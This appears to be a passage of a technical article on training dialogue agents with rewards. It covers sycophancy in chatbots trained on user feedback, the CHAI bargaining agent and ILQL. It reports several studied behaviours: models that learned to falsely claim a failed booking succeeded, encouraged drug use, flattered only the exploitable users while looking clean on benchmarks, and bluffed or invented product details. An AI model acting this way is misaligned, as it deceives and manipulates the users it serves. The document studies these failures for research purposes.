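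Jaques and colleagues noticed in 2019 that every bot trained on users' reactions had become more cheerful and supportive, most of all the one trained only to make users laugh. Laughter was extremely rare, so the training logs may have contained little information about it beyond its link to friendly talk. The laughter bot also received the lowest votes of the eight bots trained on a single reward.

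The team measured the change by counting phrases from lists that they drew up after seeing the bots' output. The supportive phrases include "you're right" and "that's a good idea", which express agreement, and "I'm in the same boat", which no program can truthfully say. In 2020 they added a list of compliments, such as "you are beautiful" and "you're the best", but they don't report how often each trained bot used them. The evidence therefore shows that cheerfulness increased, but not how much the bots flattered users.

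The reward is the most likely cause of the increase. In 2019 no part of it directly scored cheerful words, yet all the bots trained on users' reactions came to use more of them. In 2020 the bot rewarded for positive sentiment in its own messages was measurably more positive than the pretrained model in conversations with new people. The phrases could have come from the Reddit text or from the chatbots in the logs. Separating these sources would have required another bot fine-tuned on the same logs without any reward, and the team did not include one.

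### The harm the method was meant to prevent

Jaques and colleagues begin the 2020 paper by asking how a bot can learn from people without the risk of learning harmful behaviour from them. They were thinking of a chatbot that Microsoft deleted in 2016, within a day of its release, after it began praising Hitler. They trained their own bot offline so that they could examine it before anyone else talked to it. They also removed 882 pairs from the logs, about 2%, for profanity, invalid input or one-character messages.

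The researchers did not test how well this protection worked. They trained no bot on the unfiltered logs for comparison, and no one deliberately tried to corrupt the logs. They describe a program for scoring toxic language, but they did not include it in the final reward and report no toxicity scores for the trained bots. They did chat with the bots themselves while choosing which version to use. A profanity filter also can't remove insincere kindness, which a reward for pleased reactions is more likely to encourage than profanity.

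### Longer chats and more hearts

Companies later applied the same idea to products with millions of users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model, a program that predicts how well a reply will score, on logs from the Chai Research chatbot platform. The platform then generated several candidate replies and rejected the low-scoring ones, without changing the chatbot. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Either flattery or better conversation could produce such gains, and these measures don't distinguish between them.

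Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million logged messages from Meta's AI chatbot to predict which ones users would react to with a heart. They then trained a language model on a weighted mix of this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%, from about 0.1% of messages to about 0.128%.

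The model's tone became more positive, with more exclamation marks, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye too often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes repeated its farewell in consecutive turns. In the logs, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation that went well. The model therefore learned to say goodbye more often, although the farewells had probably not caused the hearts. This is the same kind of error as crediting a sales line for the better television in the first section.

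Han and colleagues measured tone with a sentiment classifier, which can't distinguish deserved praise from flattery. Their reward model had one clear bias against candour. It sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users rarely reward a refusal.

### Thumbs-up from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users approve of harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then had it talk to the users again.

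In one scenario, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to dislike hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which Williams and colleagues count as lying. When users discussed a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, the model learned to encourage them. The model was already inclined to endorse users' political opinions, and it learned to agree with them more strongly.

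The team then made most of the simulated users respond well to honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave such encouragement only to them. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement by AI systems) often did not increase after training, and did not increase at all in the 2% condition.

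These results are good evidence that training a model on user approval can make it deceive users and agree with them in harmful ways, even if it rarely did either before. The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of bad replies, so the results do not show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues argue that these behaviors can emerge even if only a small minority of real people approve of bad replies. They did not test their models on real users, partly for ethical reasons.

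The model could also discover tactics that an offline learner might never find, because it tried new replies in every round and got feedback on whether they earned approval. An agent trained on human-to-human transcripts would learn to invent a booking only if people in the transcripts had done something similar, or if errors in its estimates or phrases from its pretraining led it to do so.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

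A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Together they weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought that it had probably amplified the shift. In a shorter statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company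 said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs data, so its account of the data's effect is an informed judgement. The decision to release the update is more direct evidence that approval can mislead. A small group of users had tried the model and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' response.

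This training was not offline either, because OpenAI's models write new replies during reinforcement learning and reward signals score each one. Users gave the thumbs ratings to ChatGPT's messages, not to messages from a human salesperson or persuader.

### Which rewards invite flattery, and what reduced it

Rewards based on positive sentiment in the next reply, laughter, hearts or thumbs-up all favor messages that please the user immediately. Flattery or false reassurance can please the user as much as a useful answer, and the user may not realize until later, if ever, that they were misled. The evidence that these rewards encourage such behavior is strongest for thumbs-up, and comes from Williams and colleagues' simulations and OpenAI's account. For the other signals, the studies found more cheerful language but did not measure flattery. Rewarding a bot for avoiding repetition does not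 give it an incentive to flatter or falsely reassure.

None of these studies trained an agent on conversations between people. A reward of this kind could be added to human transcripts, for example by using the ratings that negotiators gave each other in Chawla and colleagues' campsite task. Snell and colleagues did use upvotes on Reddit comments as a reward. If compliments in the transcripts tended to come before approval, the trained agent would probably give them more often than the original speakers did, but we can't tell from the chatbot results how much more often.

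The simplest correction is to give approval less weight. When Han and colleagues reduced the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1, they no longer saw the repeated farewells, and the loss in the helpfulness score shrank from 16% to 4%. The change also eliminated about two-thirds of the gain in hearts, and "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the version trained with no weight on hearts.

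Williams and colleagues had less success in their harsher setting. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although the models did better on standard safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking scenario, however, this filter blocked the obvious deception without changing what users approved of. The model stopped lying about whether the booking had succeeded and began to talk users out of it, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

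OpenAI tried penalising sycophancy itself when training GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The models differed in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

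*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which training must not increase the model's agreement with users' opinions at all. Of the policies that meet this limit, the method selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would otherwise have produced. Both this limit and OpenAI's score depend on measuring agreement accurately. OpenAI's live figures come from a random sample of replies, and if a model flattered only 2% of its users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, about 98% of that sample would look normal.

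## CHAI: a bargaining agent trained on Craigslist role-play (2022)

Verma and colleagues rewarded their Craigslist seller, CHAI, for the sale price, not for the buyer's reactions. The name is short for "chatbot AI" and is unrelated to the Chai Research platform. CHAI's language model writes possible replies, and a separate network scores each one by its expected reward.

### From five proposals to one reply

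Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on the transcripts, each with its advertisement. They replaced every price with a placeholder, so the model learned to write sentences with a gap for the price. They also turned the formal moves into the words "offer", "accept" and "reject", so the model could propose a move by writing the word.

At each turn, the model generates five replies. CHAI separately draws five random prices between 70% and 100% of the previously offered price, a range that roughly matches what the human sellers did. Pairing each reply with each price gives 25 combinations. The scoring network then estimates a Q-value for each combination from the price, the type of move, and GPT-2's numerical representation of the conversation with and without the generated reply.

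According to the paper, CHAI draws a pair at random with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the pair's score, because always choosing the highest-scoring pair made its replies too uniform. A pair that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Verma and colleagues' project page instead describes CHAI as choosing the highest-scoring pair.

### How the network learned its scores

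Where ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over every possible reply, CHAI's training takes it over a few replies from GPT-2:

Q_target(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E_s′ E_{a₁,…,a_N ∼ μ} [max_i Q̄(s′, a_i)]

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the human seller's reply, r is the reward and s′ is the conversation after the buyer responds. The term μ is the source of proposals, which is GPT-2 for the words and a random draw for the prices. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the scoring network, which keeps the target from shifting with every training step. To save computing time, the researchers generated five replies for each recorded turn in advance and reused them throughout training.

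For example, to score the television seller's $245 proposal during training, CHAI uses GPT-2 to generate possible replies to the buyer's $225 bid, scores those replies, and uses the highest score to calculate the proposal's. If every reply were worth 7.0, the highest of five guesses would be around 8.2, compared with 10.2 for the thousand guesses in the first section's example. The guesses should also be more accurate, because GPT-2's proposals resemble the replies on which the network trained.

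The CHAI-CQL variant adds the conservative Q-learning term, which lowers Q-values in general, especially the highest, and raises those of recorded replies. A third variant, CHAI-BRAC, learns which prices to propose, with a penalty for departing from those in the data.

CHAI can send only sentences that the fine-tuned GPT-2 proposes. The reward trains only the scoring network, so it affects only how often CHAI chooses each sentence. In the first section's invented table, one proposal in ten mentions another buyer who is coming tonight. At that rate, at least one of the five proposals would contain the line in 41% of turns, so an agent that always picked it would use it in 41% of turns at most. With the table's Q-values and CHAI's random draw, the rate would be about 21%, or about double the 10% rate at which GPT-2 proposes the line.

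The same limit restricts useful strategies. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) adapted CHAI to learn online and compared it with their own method, mostly on guessing games and a simulated shopping site. CHAI improved faster at first but often ended up worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that choosing among five samples from an unchanging model leaves only "a narrow margin for policy improvement".

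### Tests with bots and with people

Verma and colleagues first tested their sellers against five buyer bots, with 200 negotiations for each pairing. Three of the buyers were the agents that He and colleagues had trained for utility, fairness and length. The other two followed hand-written rules. One split the difference between the two sides' offers, and the other, called "Stingy", moved only a quarter of the way. Revenue in the table is the average sale price as a fraction of the list price, counting failed negotiations as zero.

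| Seller | Deals closed | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CHAI-CQL (conservative) | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI with proposals only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI-BRAC (learned prices) | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| He et al., length reward | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| He et al., fairness reward | 72.8% | 0.54 |
| He et al., utility reward | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| Lewis et al., reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Lewis et al., imitation only | 43.2% | 0.28 |
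| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |

CHAI-CQL closed significantly more deals than the older agent with the length reward, but the difference in revenue could easily be due to chance. The averages also depend on which buyers took part. The older fairness agent closed no deals with the buyer version of itself, but against the other four buyers it averaged a 91% deal rate and revenue of 0.68, ahead of CHAI-CQL's 86% and 0.62.

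The gap between CHAI and GPT-2 alone is much larger, and Verma and colleagues credit it to offline reinforcement learning. However, CHAI also had the hand-set price range, which the plain model seems to have lacked. In one printed conversation, the plain model asked $2,800 a month for a flat advertised at $979. CHAI draws its prices from the set range, which excludes a jump like that before the learned scores are applied. The researchers did not test GPT-2 with the same price range and no scoring network, which would have separated the two effects.

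They then asked 16 unpaid volunteers to negotiate twice with each of three agents: CHAI in its simplest form, GPT-2 alone and the older utility agent. The volunteers rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| Agent | Fluent | Coherent | On topic | Human-like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHAI | 4.31 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 3.47 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 4.06 | 2.66 | 3.63 | 2.50 |
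| He et al., utility reward | 3.56 | 2.47 | 3.09 | 2.13 |

CHAI came first on all four measures, with a clear lead in coherence and human-likeness. The utility agent was a weak baseline for human-likeness. In He and colleagues' own tests, people gave it 2.8 out of 5 for reasonable human behaviour, compared with 3.6 for a version with some hand-written rules. The CHAI researchers also recorded the price and outcome of each conversation with the volunteers but published no averages, so there is no evidence that CHAI got better prices from people.

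None of the four ratings measured honesty. The volunteers could see the advertisement, so they might have noticed a claim that contradicted it, and they would probably have given a lower coherence rating to a seller that contradicted itself. But they could not check an answer about how long the seller had owned the item.

### Five rewards for the same seller

Verma and colleagues trained CHAI on five rewards and had each version negotiate 50 times with the buyer bot that splits the difference. Prices and revenue are given as fractions of the list price, with standard deviations.

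| Reward | Deals closed | Price asked | Price accepted | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price alone: 10 × sale price | 34% | 0.96 ± 0.29 | 0.76 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.42 |
| Standard: 10 × sale price, −20 for a rejection | 66% | 0.84 ± 0.14 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.38 |
| Acceptance: +20 for any sale, −20 for a rejection | 74% | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.74 ± 0.13 | 0.55 ± 0.35 |
| Fairness: a price midway between the two sides' targets | 76% | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.75 ± 0.13 | 0.57 ± 0.34 |
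| Larger penalty: standard, with a bigger loss for a rejection | 90% | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.26 |

Two of the accepted prices seem to be swapped in the paper. Revenue should equal the share of deals closed times the average accepted price, and it nearly does in the last three rows. It doesn't for the price-only reward (0.34 × 0.76 = 0.26) or the standard reward (0.66 × 0.87 = 0.57). Swapping 0.76 and 0.87 gives 0.30 and 0.50, which are close to the printed revenues. The swap would also mean that the agent rewarded for price alone got the highest prices when it sold.

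The rewards differ mainly in how much risk of losing the sale they justify. Suppose a seller could be sure of 77% of the list price but could ask for 96% instead. If its reward were the price alone, it should ask for more when the chance of losing the sale is below 20%. Under the standard reward, that limit is about 6%. The paper doesn't give the size of the larger penalty, but a penalty of −40 would put the limit below 4%. An agent with the acceptance reward gains nothing from a higher price, so it has no reason to take any risk. It still asked for 80% of the list price on average, probably because the sampled prices never let it cut its price by more than 30% at a time.

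The fairness reward penalises prices that are too high or too low. The midpoint between the list price and the buyer's hidden target is 75%, 85% or 95% of the list price, and the average accepted price is 75%, the lowest of these. The fairness version fell between the price-only and larger-penalty versions in both asking price and deals closed.

The risk calculation explains why the agent rewarded for price alone asked for more than the others, but not why it earned the least money. A seller that maximised revenue would have lowered its price for this buyer. Verma and colleagues do not discuss the failure. One likely cause is that people in the role-play usually reached a deal, so the transcripts contain few examples of a high price driving a buyer away. A penalty of −20 gives each of those examples more weight. The random choice of reply may also have contributed. Without the penalty, all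 rewards lie between zero and about ten, so the scores of competing replies are closer together and CHAI chooses among them more randomly.

With 50 negotiations per reward, the margin of error on the share of deals closed is about 13 percentage points for most versions, so the standard, acceptance and fairness versions could be equally good at closing deals. The price-only and larger-penalty versions differ enough from the standard version for the differences to be credible.

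The researchers did not record what the five versions told the buyer about the goods, so the effect of the reward on truthfulness is unmeasured. A seller that holds out for 96% of the list price might make more flattering claims about the item to justify the price, or it might only repeat the number.

### What CHAI told buyers

The paper prints six conversations between CHAI and a person, and in each one CHAI made at least one claim that the advertisement didn't support. It told the iPhone buyer that it had used the phone for only a month, that it had bought it new from an Apple store, and that a charger came with it. It then arranged to meet the buyer at the store. It told another buyer that it had bought a bicycle new the year before.

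CHAI also contradicted itself. In one conversation, it was selling a $65 wireless access point advertised as "As New". When the buyer asked about damage, CHAI said there was a small scratch on the front. Later the buyer offered $10, and CHAI answered that the device was in excellent condition. The buyer pointed out that CHAI had just mentioned a scratch, and it replied, "It is not scratched." In another conversation, CHAI said it had owned a couch and love seat for a few years, and a moment later said they were brand new.

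The advertisement mentions no scratch, so CHAI's mistake, given the information it had, was admitting to one. Its denial was closer to the truth, although it looks like a lie told to protect the price. The admission also worked against the sale, as did CHAI's statement that it had paid $65 for the couch and love seat, for which it was asking $66. It described a pair of batteries as used, although the advertisement said that one was new. A seller that had learned to lie for profit would hardly make these mistakes. They look more like the errors of a model that generates a plausible answer to each question without keeping track of its earlier ones.

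CHAI's statements about its own limits are easier to judge. It wrote that it would not take less than $40 for the access point, then sold it for $35. It answered a $4 bid for the batteries with "No deal", then later accepted $4. CHAI has no minimum price, so these refusals had no basis in its instructions, and its later moves showed both to be false. Human hagglers often bluff this way, and readers may disagree about whether to call it deception.

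CHAI put little pressure on buyers in the six conversations. It asked the iPhone buyer to collect the phone within a few hours, which may be mild urgency or only a practical arrangement. The buyers were more persistent, repeating low bids until CHAI gave way, and it agreed to sell three of the six items for between 40% and 54% of the list price. The battery buyer asked twice what other offers CHAI had received. CHAI could easily have invented a rival bidder, but it only named another price.

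### Imitation or reward

GPT-2 on its own also generated false statements. For a duplex advertised at $3,395 a month with utilities paid by the tenant, it wrote that the rent included utilities. When the buyer offered $3,000, it countered with $2,200. In a negotiation over an emergency light, it wrote, "I have another offer but I can't go any lower than $13". "Another offer" may refer to a rival bid or only to a new proposal from GPT-2.

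This model had learned to imitate the sellers and had never received a reward for a sale. Imitating the transcripts, along with GPT-2's pretraining, was therefore enough to produce false claims about the goods. The transcripts contained details that human sellers had invented to stay in role.

CHAI negotiated over the same duplex and correctly said that the rent did not include utilities. This doesn't show that the reward made CHAI more accurate, because both agents took their sentences from GPT-2 models fine-tuned in the same way, and either might have given the other's answer on another try. If such a model answered correctly half the time, one pair of conversations would come out like this a quarter of the time even if the reward had no effect.

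Six conversations from CHAI and four from the plain model can't show which model produced more false statements, because the researchers chose which ones to print and only the duplex appears in both sets. The number of invented details also depends on the buyer, since a curious buyer asks more questions that the advertisement doesn't answer. Without the same count for human sellers, we can't tell whether CHAI's messages contained more invented details than those of the people it was trained on.

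Verma and colleagues do not report whether CHAI's chosen replies were more or less accurate than the average proposal, but its design would make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could save all five proposals at every turn, check each against the advertisement, and compare the chosen reply with the average of the five. Because all five come from the same model in the same conversation, any consistent difference would come from the learned scores. The saved proposals would also show how often GPT-2 generated a lie or bluff that was then rejected because of its score.

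More recently, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) did compare an agent before and after reward training. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, they trained Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B to bargain over groceries. The reward was the agent's share of the gap between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest, or zero if they reached no deal. GPT-5.2 judged how truthful the agents were about their own price limits, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. Although the agents were not rewarded for deception, training lowered the score by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. In one setup, the trained seller's average price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer.

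This makes it more plausible that a reward for profit could have made CHAI less honest, but the two cases differ in important ways. Qwen3-8B learned online, so it could try new replies and learn whether they increased its reward, which CHAI could not do. The score covers claims about price limits but not claims about the goods. Much of the dishonesty was also present before any bargaining training. On a scale where 2 means withholding information without lying, all five off-the-shelf models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when playing a side that knew both limits. In their printed example of a trained agent, the messages stayed as bland as before while the offers moved beyond what the other side could afford.

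### Whether a better reward would make CHAI truthful

Verma and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their discussion. Because reinforcement learning maximises the reward, they write, "there is no reason for CHAI to be truthful" unless the objective includes further terms. They note that language models in general have similar faults, but expect these to be easier to fix with reinforcement learning. Designing a reward can be difficult, but they consider it "a more direct lever" on an agent's behaviour than the choice of training data, which is one of the few ways to steer an ordinary language model.

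Their comparison of five rewards supports this for prices. With the same transcripts and the same way of proposing replies, changing the reward raised the share of deals closed from 34% to 90%. They did not try a reward for truthfulness. Each transcript comes with a sale price, but someone would also have to label false and ungrounded claims, or train a program to find them. The penalty for a false claim would also have to exceed what the claim adds to the reward. If saying that a phone is a month old raised its expected price by a tenth of the list price, the claim would add one point under the standard reward, and a half-point penalty would not be enough to discourage it.

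Even a large penalty would not change the five replies that GPT-2 proposes. If a buyer asks how old the phone is and the advertisement doesn't give its age, the honest answer is "I don't know." Human sellers in the role-play had little reason to say that, so GPT-2 would seldom propose it. If one proposal in fifty were honest, a set of five would include an honest one less than 10% of the time, and in the other turns the scoring network would have to choose among made-up and evasive answers. To make the honest answer available more often, the researchers would have to change the training data by adding examples of it to the conversations used to fine-tune GPT-2.

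## Implicit language Q-learning and its reward experiments (2022)

Snell and colleagues' implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) applies learned scores while a sentence is being written, whereas CHAI used them only after GPT-2 had written the sentence. ILQL estimates the future reward of every possible next token and shifts the fine-tuned model's probabilities before each token is chosen.

This lets the agent give rare replies much more often. In the previous section's example, an honest "I don't know" made up one proposal in fifty, so CHAI could use it in fewer than 10% of turns. Suppose ILQL valued this reply one point above the alternatives, the choice depended on a single token, and β, the weight on the values, was 4. The reply's probability would then rise from 2% to about 53%. ILQL would also raise the probability of a profitable lie that the fine-tuned model seldom wrote.

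ILQL adapts implicit Q-learning, an earlier method that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine tested on simulated robots in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). Kostrikov and Levine worked on both methods.

### A Bellman equation that stays within the data

Let h be everything the two speakers have written so far, a the agent's next token, and r the reward for that token, which is usually zero until the conversation ends. Let h′ be the history that follows. In the middle of the agent's message, h′ is simply h with a added. If a ends the message, h′ also includes the other speaker's reply. Ordinary Q-learning sets

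Q(h, a) = r + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) ]

where γ is the discount factor and E averages over the replies the other speaker might give. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so at every step the maximum covers about 50,000 continuations, and extrapolation error can affect all but the few that the transcripts contain. Kostrikov and colleagues remove the unrecorded actions from the equation altogether:

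Q(h, a) = r + γ · E[ max over a′ with π_D(a′|h′) > 0 of Q(h′, a′) ]

Here π_D is the behaviour policy, so the maximum now covers only tokens that the recorded speakers might have written.

This is hard to calculate directly because almost every long history occurs only once in the transcripts, followed by one recorded token, which leaves no alternatives to compare. Using the network to score tokens that other speakers might have written there would mean relying on guesses again. ILQL needs a way to estimate the value of the best recorded reply while looking at recorded replies one at a time.

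### The expectile

The solution is to train a second quantity, V(h), with a lopsided penalty for errors:

L_V = E_D[ L( Q̂(h, a) − V(h) ) ], where L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

E_D is the average over the transcripts, and Q̂ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function. The number u is the recorded token's Q-value minus the current estimate of V, and 1(u < 0) is one if u is negative and zero otherwise. An error therefore has weight τ when the token's Q-value is above V, and weight 1 − τ when it is below. The designer chooses τ between 0 and 1.

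When τ is 0.5, the two weights are equal and V settles at the average. When τ is 0.9, an error has nine times as much weight if V is too low as it does if V is too high, so V settles nearer the top of the range. The number that minimises this penalty is called an expectile.

For example, suppose speakers gave two replies equally often in similar conversations, one with a Q-value of 0 and the other with a Q-value of 10. The penalty is smallest where the two pulls balance:

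τ · (10 − V) = (1 − τ) · (V − 0)

This gives V = 10τ, so V is 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the highest value in the data.

At any lower τ, the result also depends on how common the good reply is. At τ = 0.9, V would fall from 9 to 5 if only one speaker in ten gave the reply worth 10, and to about 0.8 if only one in a hundred did. In the first section's table of invented seller replies, the Q-values average 7.0, and the highest is 8.4, for a line that one seller in ten used. Their 0.9 expectile is about 7.6. An expectile is therefore a conservative substitute for the maximum, since a reply that worked very well for a few speakers has only a small effect on it.

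V can combine replies from different conversations only if the neural network that estimates it gives similar histories similar values. A good reply in one conversation then raises V in others like it. If the network wrongly treats two situations as similar, a reply that worked in one will raise V in the other, even though it would have failed there.

### Separating good replies from good luck

A simpler design would apply the expectile directly to the results of each reply, without a separate V. Kostrikov and colleagues reject it because it can favor a reply that sometimes gets lucky over one that does better on average. Suppose half of all buyers accept an ultimatum, earning the seller 10, and the other half walk away, earning the seller nothing, while a polite counter-offer always earns 7. The 0.9 expectile of the ultimatum's results is 9, so the ultimatum would look better than the counter-offer,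 even though the ultimatum earns only 5 on average.

The remedy is to use the expectile only for what the agent can choose, and an ordinary average for what it can't. V takes an expectile over the agent's possible replies, and Q takes an average over the other speaker's reactions:

L_Q = E_D[ ( r + γ · V(h′) − Q(h, a) )² ]

The squared error penalises high and low estimates equally, so Q settles at the average. With this loss, the ultimatum gets a Q-value of 5 and the counter-offer gets 7. Training reduces L_V and L_Q together. V learns from the Q-values of recorded tokens and Q learns from the V of the recorded next history, so neither loss requires the value of an unrecorded token. To further limit overestimation, Kostrikov and colleagues train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate.

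This separation works less well in real conversations than in theory. Two buyers almost never receive the same message after the same history, so the network averages out luck only if it treats their conversations as similar. With few transcripts, a large network can instead memorise that one particular ultimatum succeeded.

### The conservative term

L_V and L_Q avoid unrecorded tokens during training, but the agent still needs a Q-value for every token when it writes. The two losses leave the values of unrecorded tokens more or less arbitrary, so some could be very high by accident. ILQL therefore adds a version of the conservative term described in the first section:

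L_C = E_D[ log Σ exp Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

The sum runs over every token a′ in the vocabulary, and a is the recorded token. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest Q-value, so the term is large when some token has a much higher Q-value than the recorded one. If there are only two tokens, a recorded one with a Q-value of 7 and an unrecorded one with a Q-value of 9, the term is about 2.1. If training lowers the unrecorded token's Q-value to 5, the term falls to about 0.13.

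The full training loss is L_Q + L_V + α · L_C, where α sets the strength of the conservative term, L_C. This term has the same mathematical form as the supervised fine-tuning loss, so on its own it would be lowest when the Q-values reflected only how often speakers used each token. A high α therefore makes common wording look somewhat more valuable than it is and keeps the agent closer to imitation than the reward alone would justify.

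### From values to words

ILQL chooses each token by the weighting rule from the first section:

π(a|h) ∝ π_SFT(a|h) · exp( β · ( Q(h, a) − V(h) ) )

Here π_SFT is the fine-tuned model's probability, and ∝ stands for the rescaling. V is the same for every token at a given point, so it cancels in the rescaling and only differences between Q-values affect the choice. V matters mainly in training.

Suppose the television seller has written "$245" and can stop there or add the word "with", which usually leads to an offer of delivery. The fine-tuned model gives "with" a probability of 40% and stopping 60%. The Q-value is 7.6 for "with" and 7.2 for stopping. The probability of "with" rises to 50% at β = 1 and 77% at β = 4. The boost comes at the word where the two replies diverge. Once the seller has written "with", V already reflects the likely delivery offer, so the words that complete the offer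 get little further boost.

Kostrikov and colleagues use the same exponential weights to train a new policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. ILQL instead leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities only during generation, which is why *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) groups it with methods that steer a frozen language model using learned values. A designer can change β without retraining. Changing the reward requires training new Q- and V-functions, but the fine-tuned model can stay the same.

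### One step of improvement or many

Simpler methods estimate how well the dialogue goes after each token if the recorded speakers continue as usual, then favour the tokens with the best estimates. Researchers call this single-step learning because it improves on the speakers' behaviour only once. ILQL is a multi-step method, which means it estimates a token's value by assuming that the agent will also choose well afterwards.

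Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with sentences that begin "The movie was" or "The movie wasn't". In the following version, the endings and scores are invented, and the reward is for praise. Of the writers who begin with "The movie was", four in five end with "terrible", which scores 0, and one in five with "wonderful", which scores 10. Of those who begin with "The movie wasn't", half end with "bad", which scores 6, and half with "good", which scores 2.

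| Opening | Average of the recorded endings | Expectile at τ = 0.9 | Best recorded ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The movie was | 2 | 6.9 | 10 |
| The movie wasn't | 4 | 5.6 | 6 |

A single-step learner uses the averages and picks "wasn't", because most people who wrote "was" went on to complain. It then picks "bad" and scores 6. ILQL uses the expectiles and picks "was", because the agent can follow it with "wonderful".

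Repeating this across a whole conversation allows the recombination described in the first section. Kostrikov and colleagues found that single-step methods did very poorly on mazes where a simulated robot had to combine pieces of several bad routes, while their method did well. However, a maze's walls are the same on every route, whereas a buyer who has just heard a generous opening may not react to a hard demand as the recorded buyers did, and no transcript shows how that buyer would react.

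### Penalising the other speaker's answers

The first of the two experiments most relevant to rewards used Visual Dialogue, a collection of human conversations in which one person can see a picture and the other asks questions about it. Snell and colleagues trained agents to ask the questions under three rewards. The standard reward favoured questions whose answers helped to identify the picture. The second added a penalty whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". The third also penalised other short answers that conveyed little information.

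The penalty depends on the answer to the agent's question, so a filter on the agent's own messages could not apply it. Value learning can handle this because the Q-value of each word in a question includes the average penalty from the answers that followed similar questions in the data. A designer could use the same approach to penalise a persuasion agent when the listener says they feel pushed.

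When scored by the stricter reward, where a number closer to zero is better, the agent trained on the narrow yes/no penalty got −8.24 and the agent trained on the stricter reward itself got −6.57. Both agents used the same learning method and the same conversations, so the different training rewards probably explain the gap.

The designers wanted the agent to ask questions that drew informative answers, but the narrow penalty covered only the words "yes" and "no". The agent could avoid the penalty with questions that drew answers such as "not that I can see", which is little more informative than "no". The scores don't show whether the agent trained with this penalty moved towards such questions or merely had no reason to give them up.

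The same thing could happen with a penalty for pressure. If a reward subtracted points only when the listener wrote "stop asking me", an agent could keep pushing listeners who were too polite to write it. The stricter penalty in this experiment worked better because it covered more of the answers the researchers wanted to avoid, which were fairly easy to list. Signs of discomfort would be harder to list because people show discomfort in many more ways than they say no.

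### Upvotes and toxicity on Reddit

In the second experiment, the agents learned from Reddit comments. Some earned reward for writing comments likely to get upvotes. Another earned reward for avoiding toxicity, which Snell and colleagues measured with OpenAI's content filter. A comment scored 0 if the filter did not flag it and −5 if the filter rated it moderately toxic.

The agents rewarded for upvotes scored −5.00 for toxicity, while the agent rewarded for avoiding toxicity scored 0.0. They all learned from the same comments, so on this measure, changing the reward was enough to prevent toxic output without removing toxic comments from the training data.

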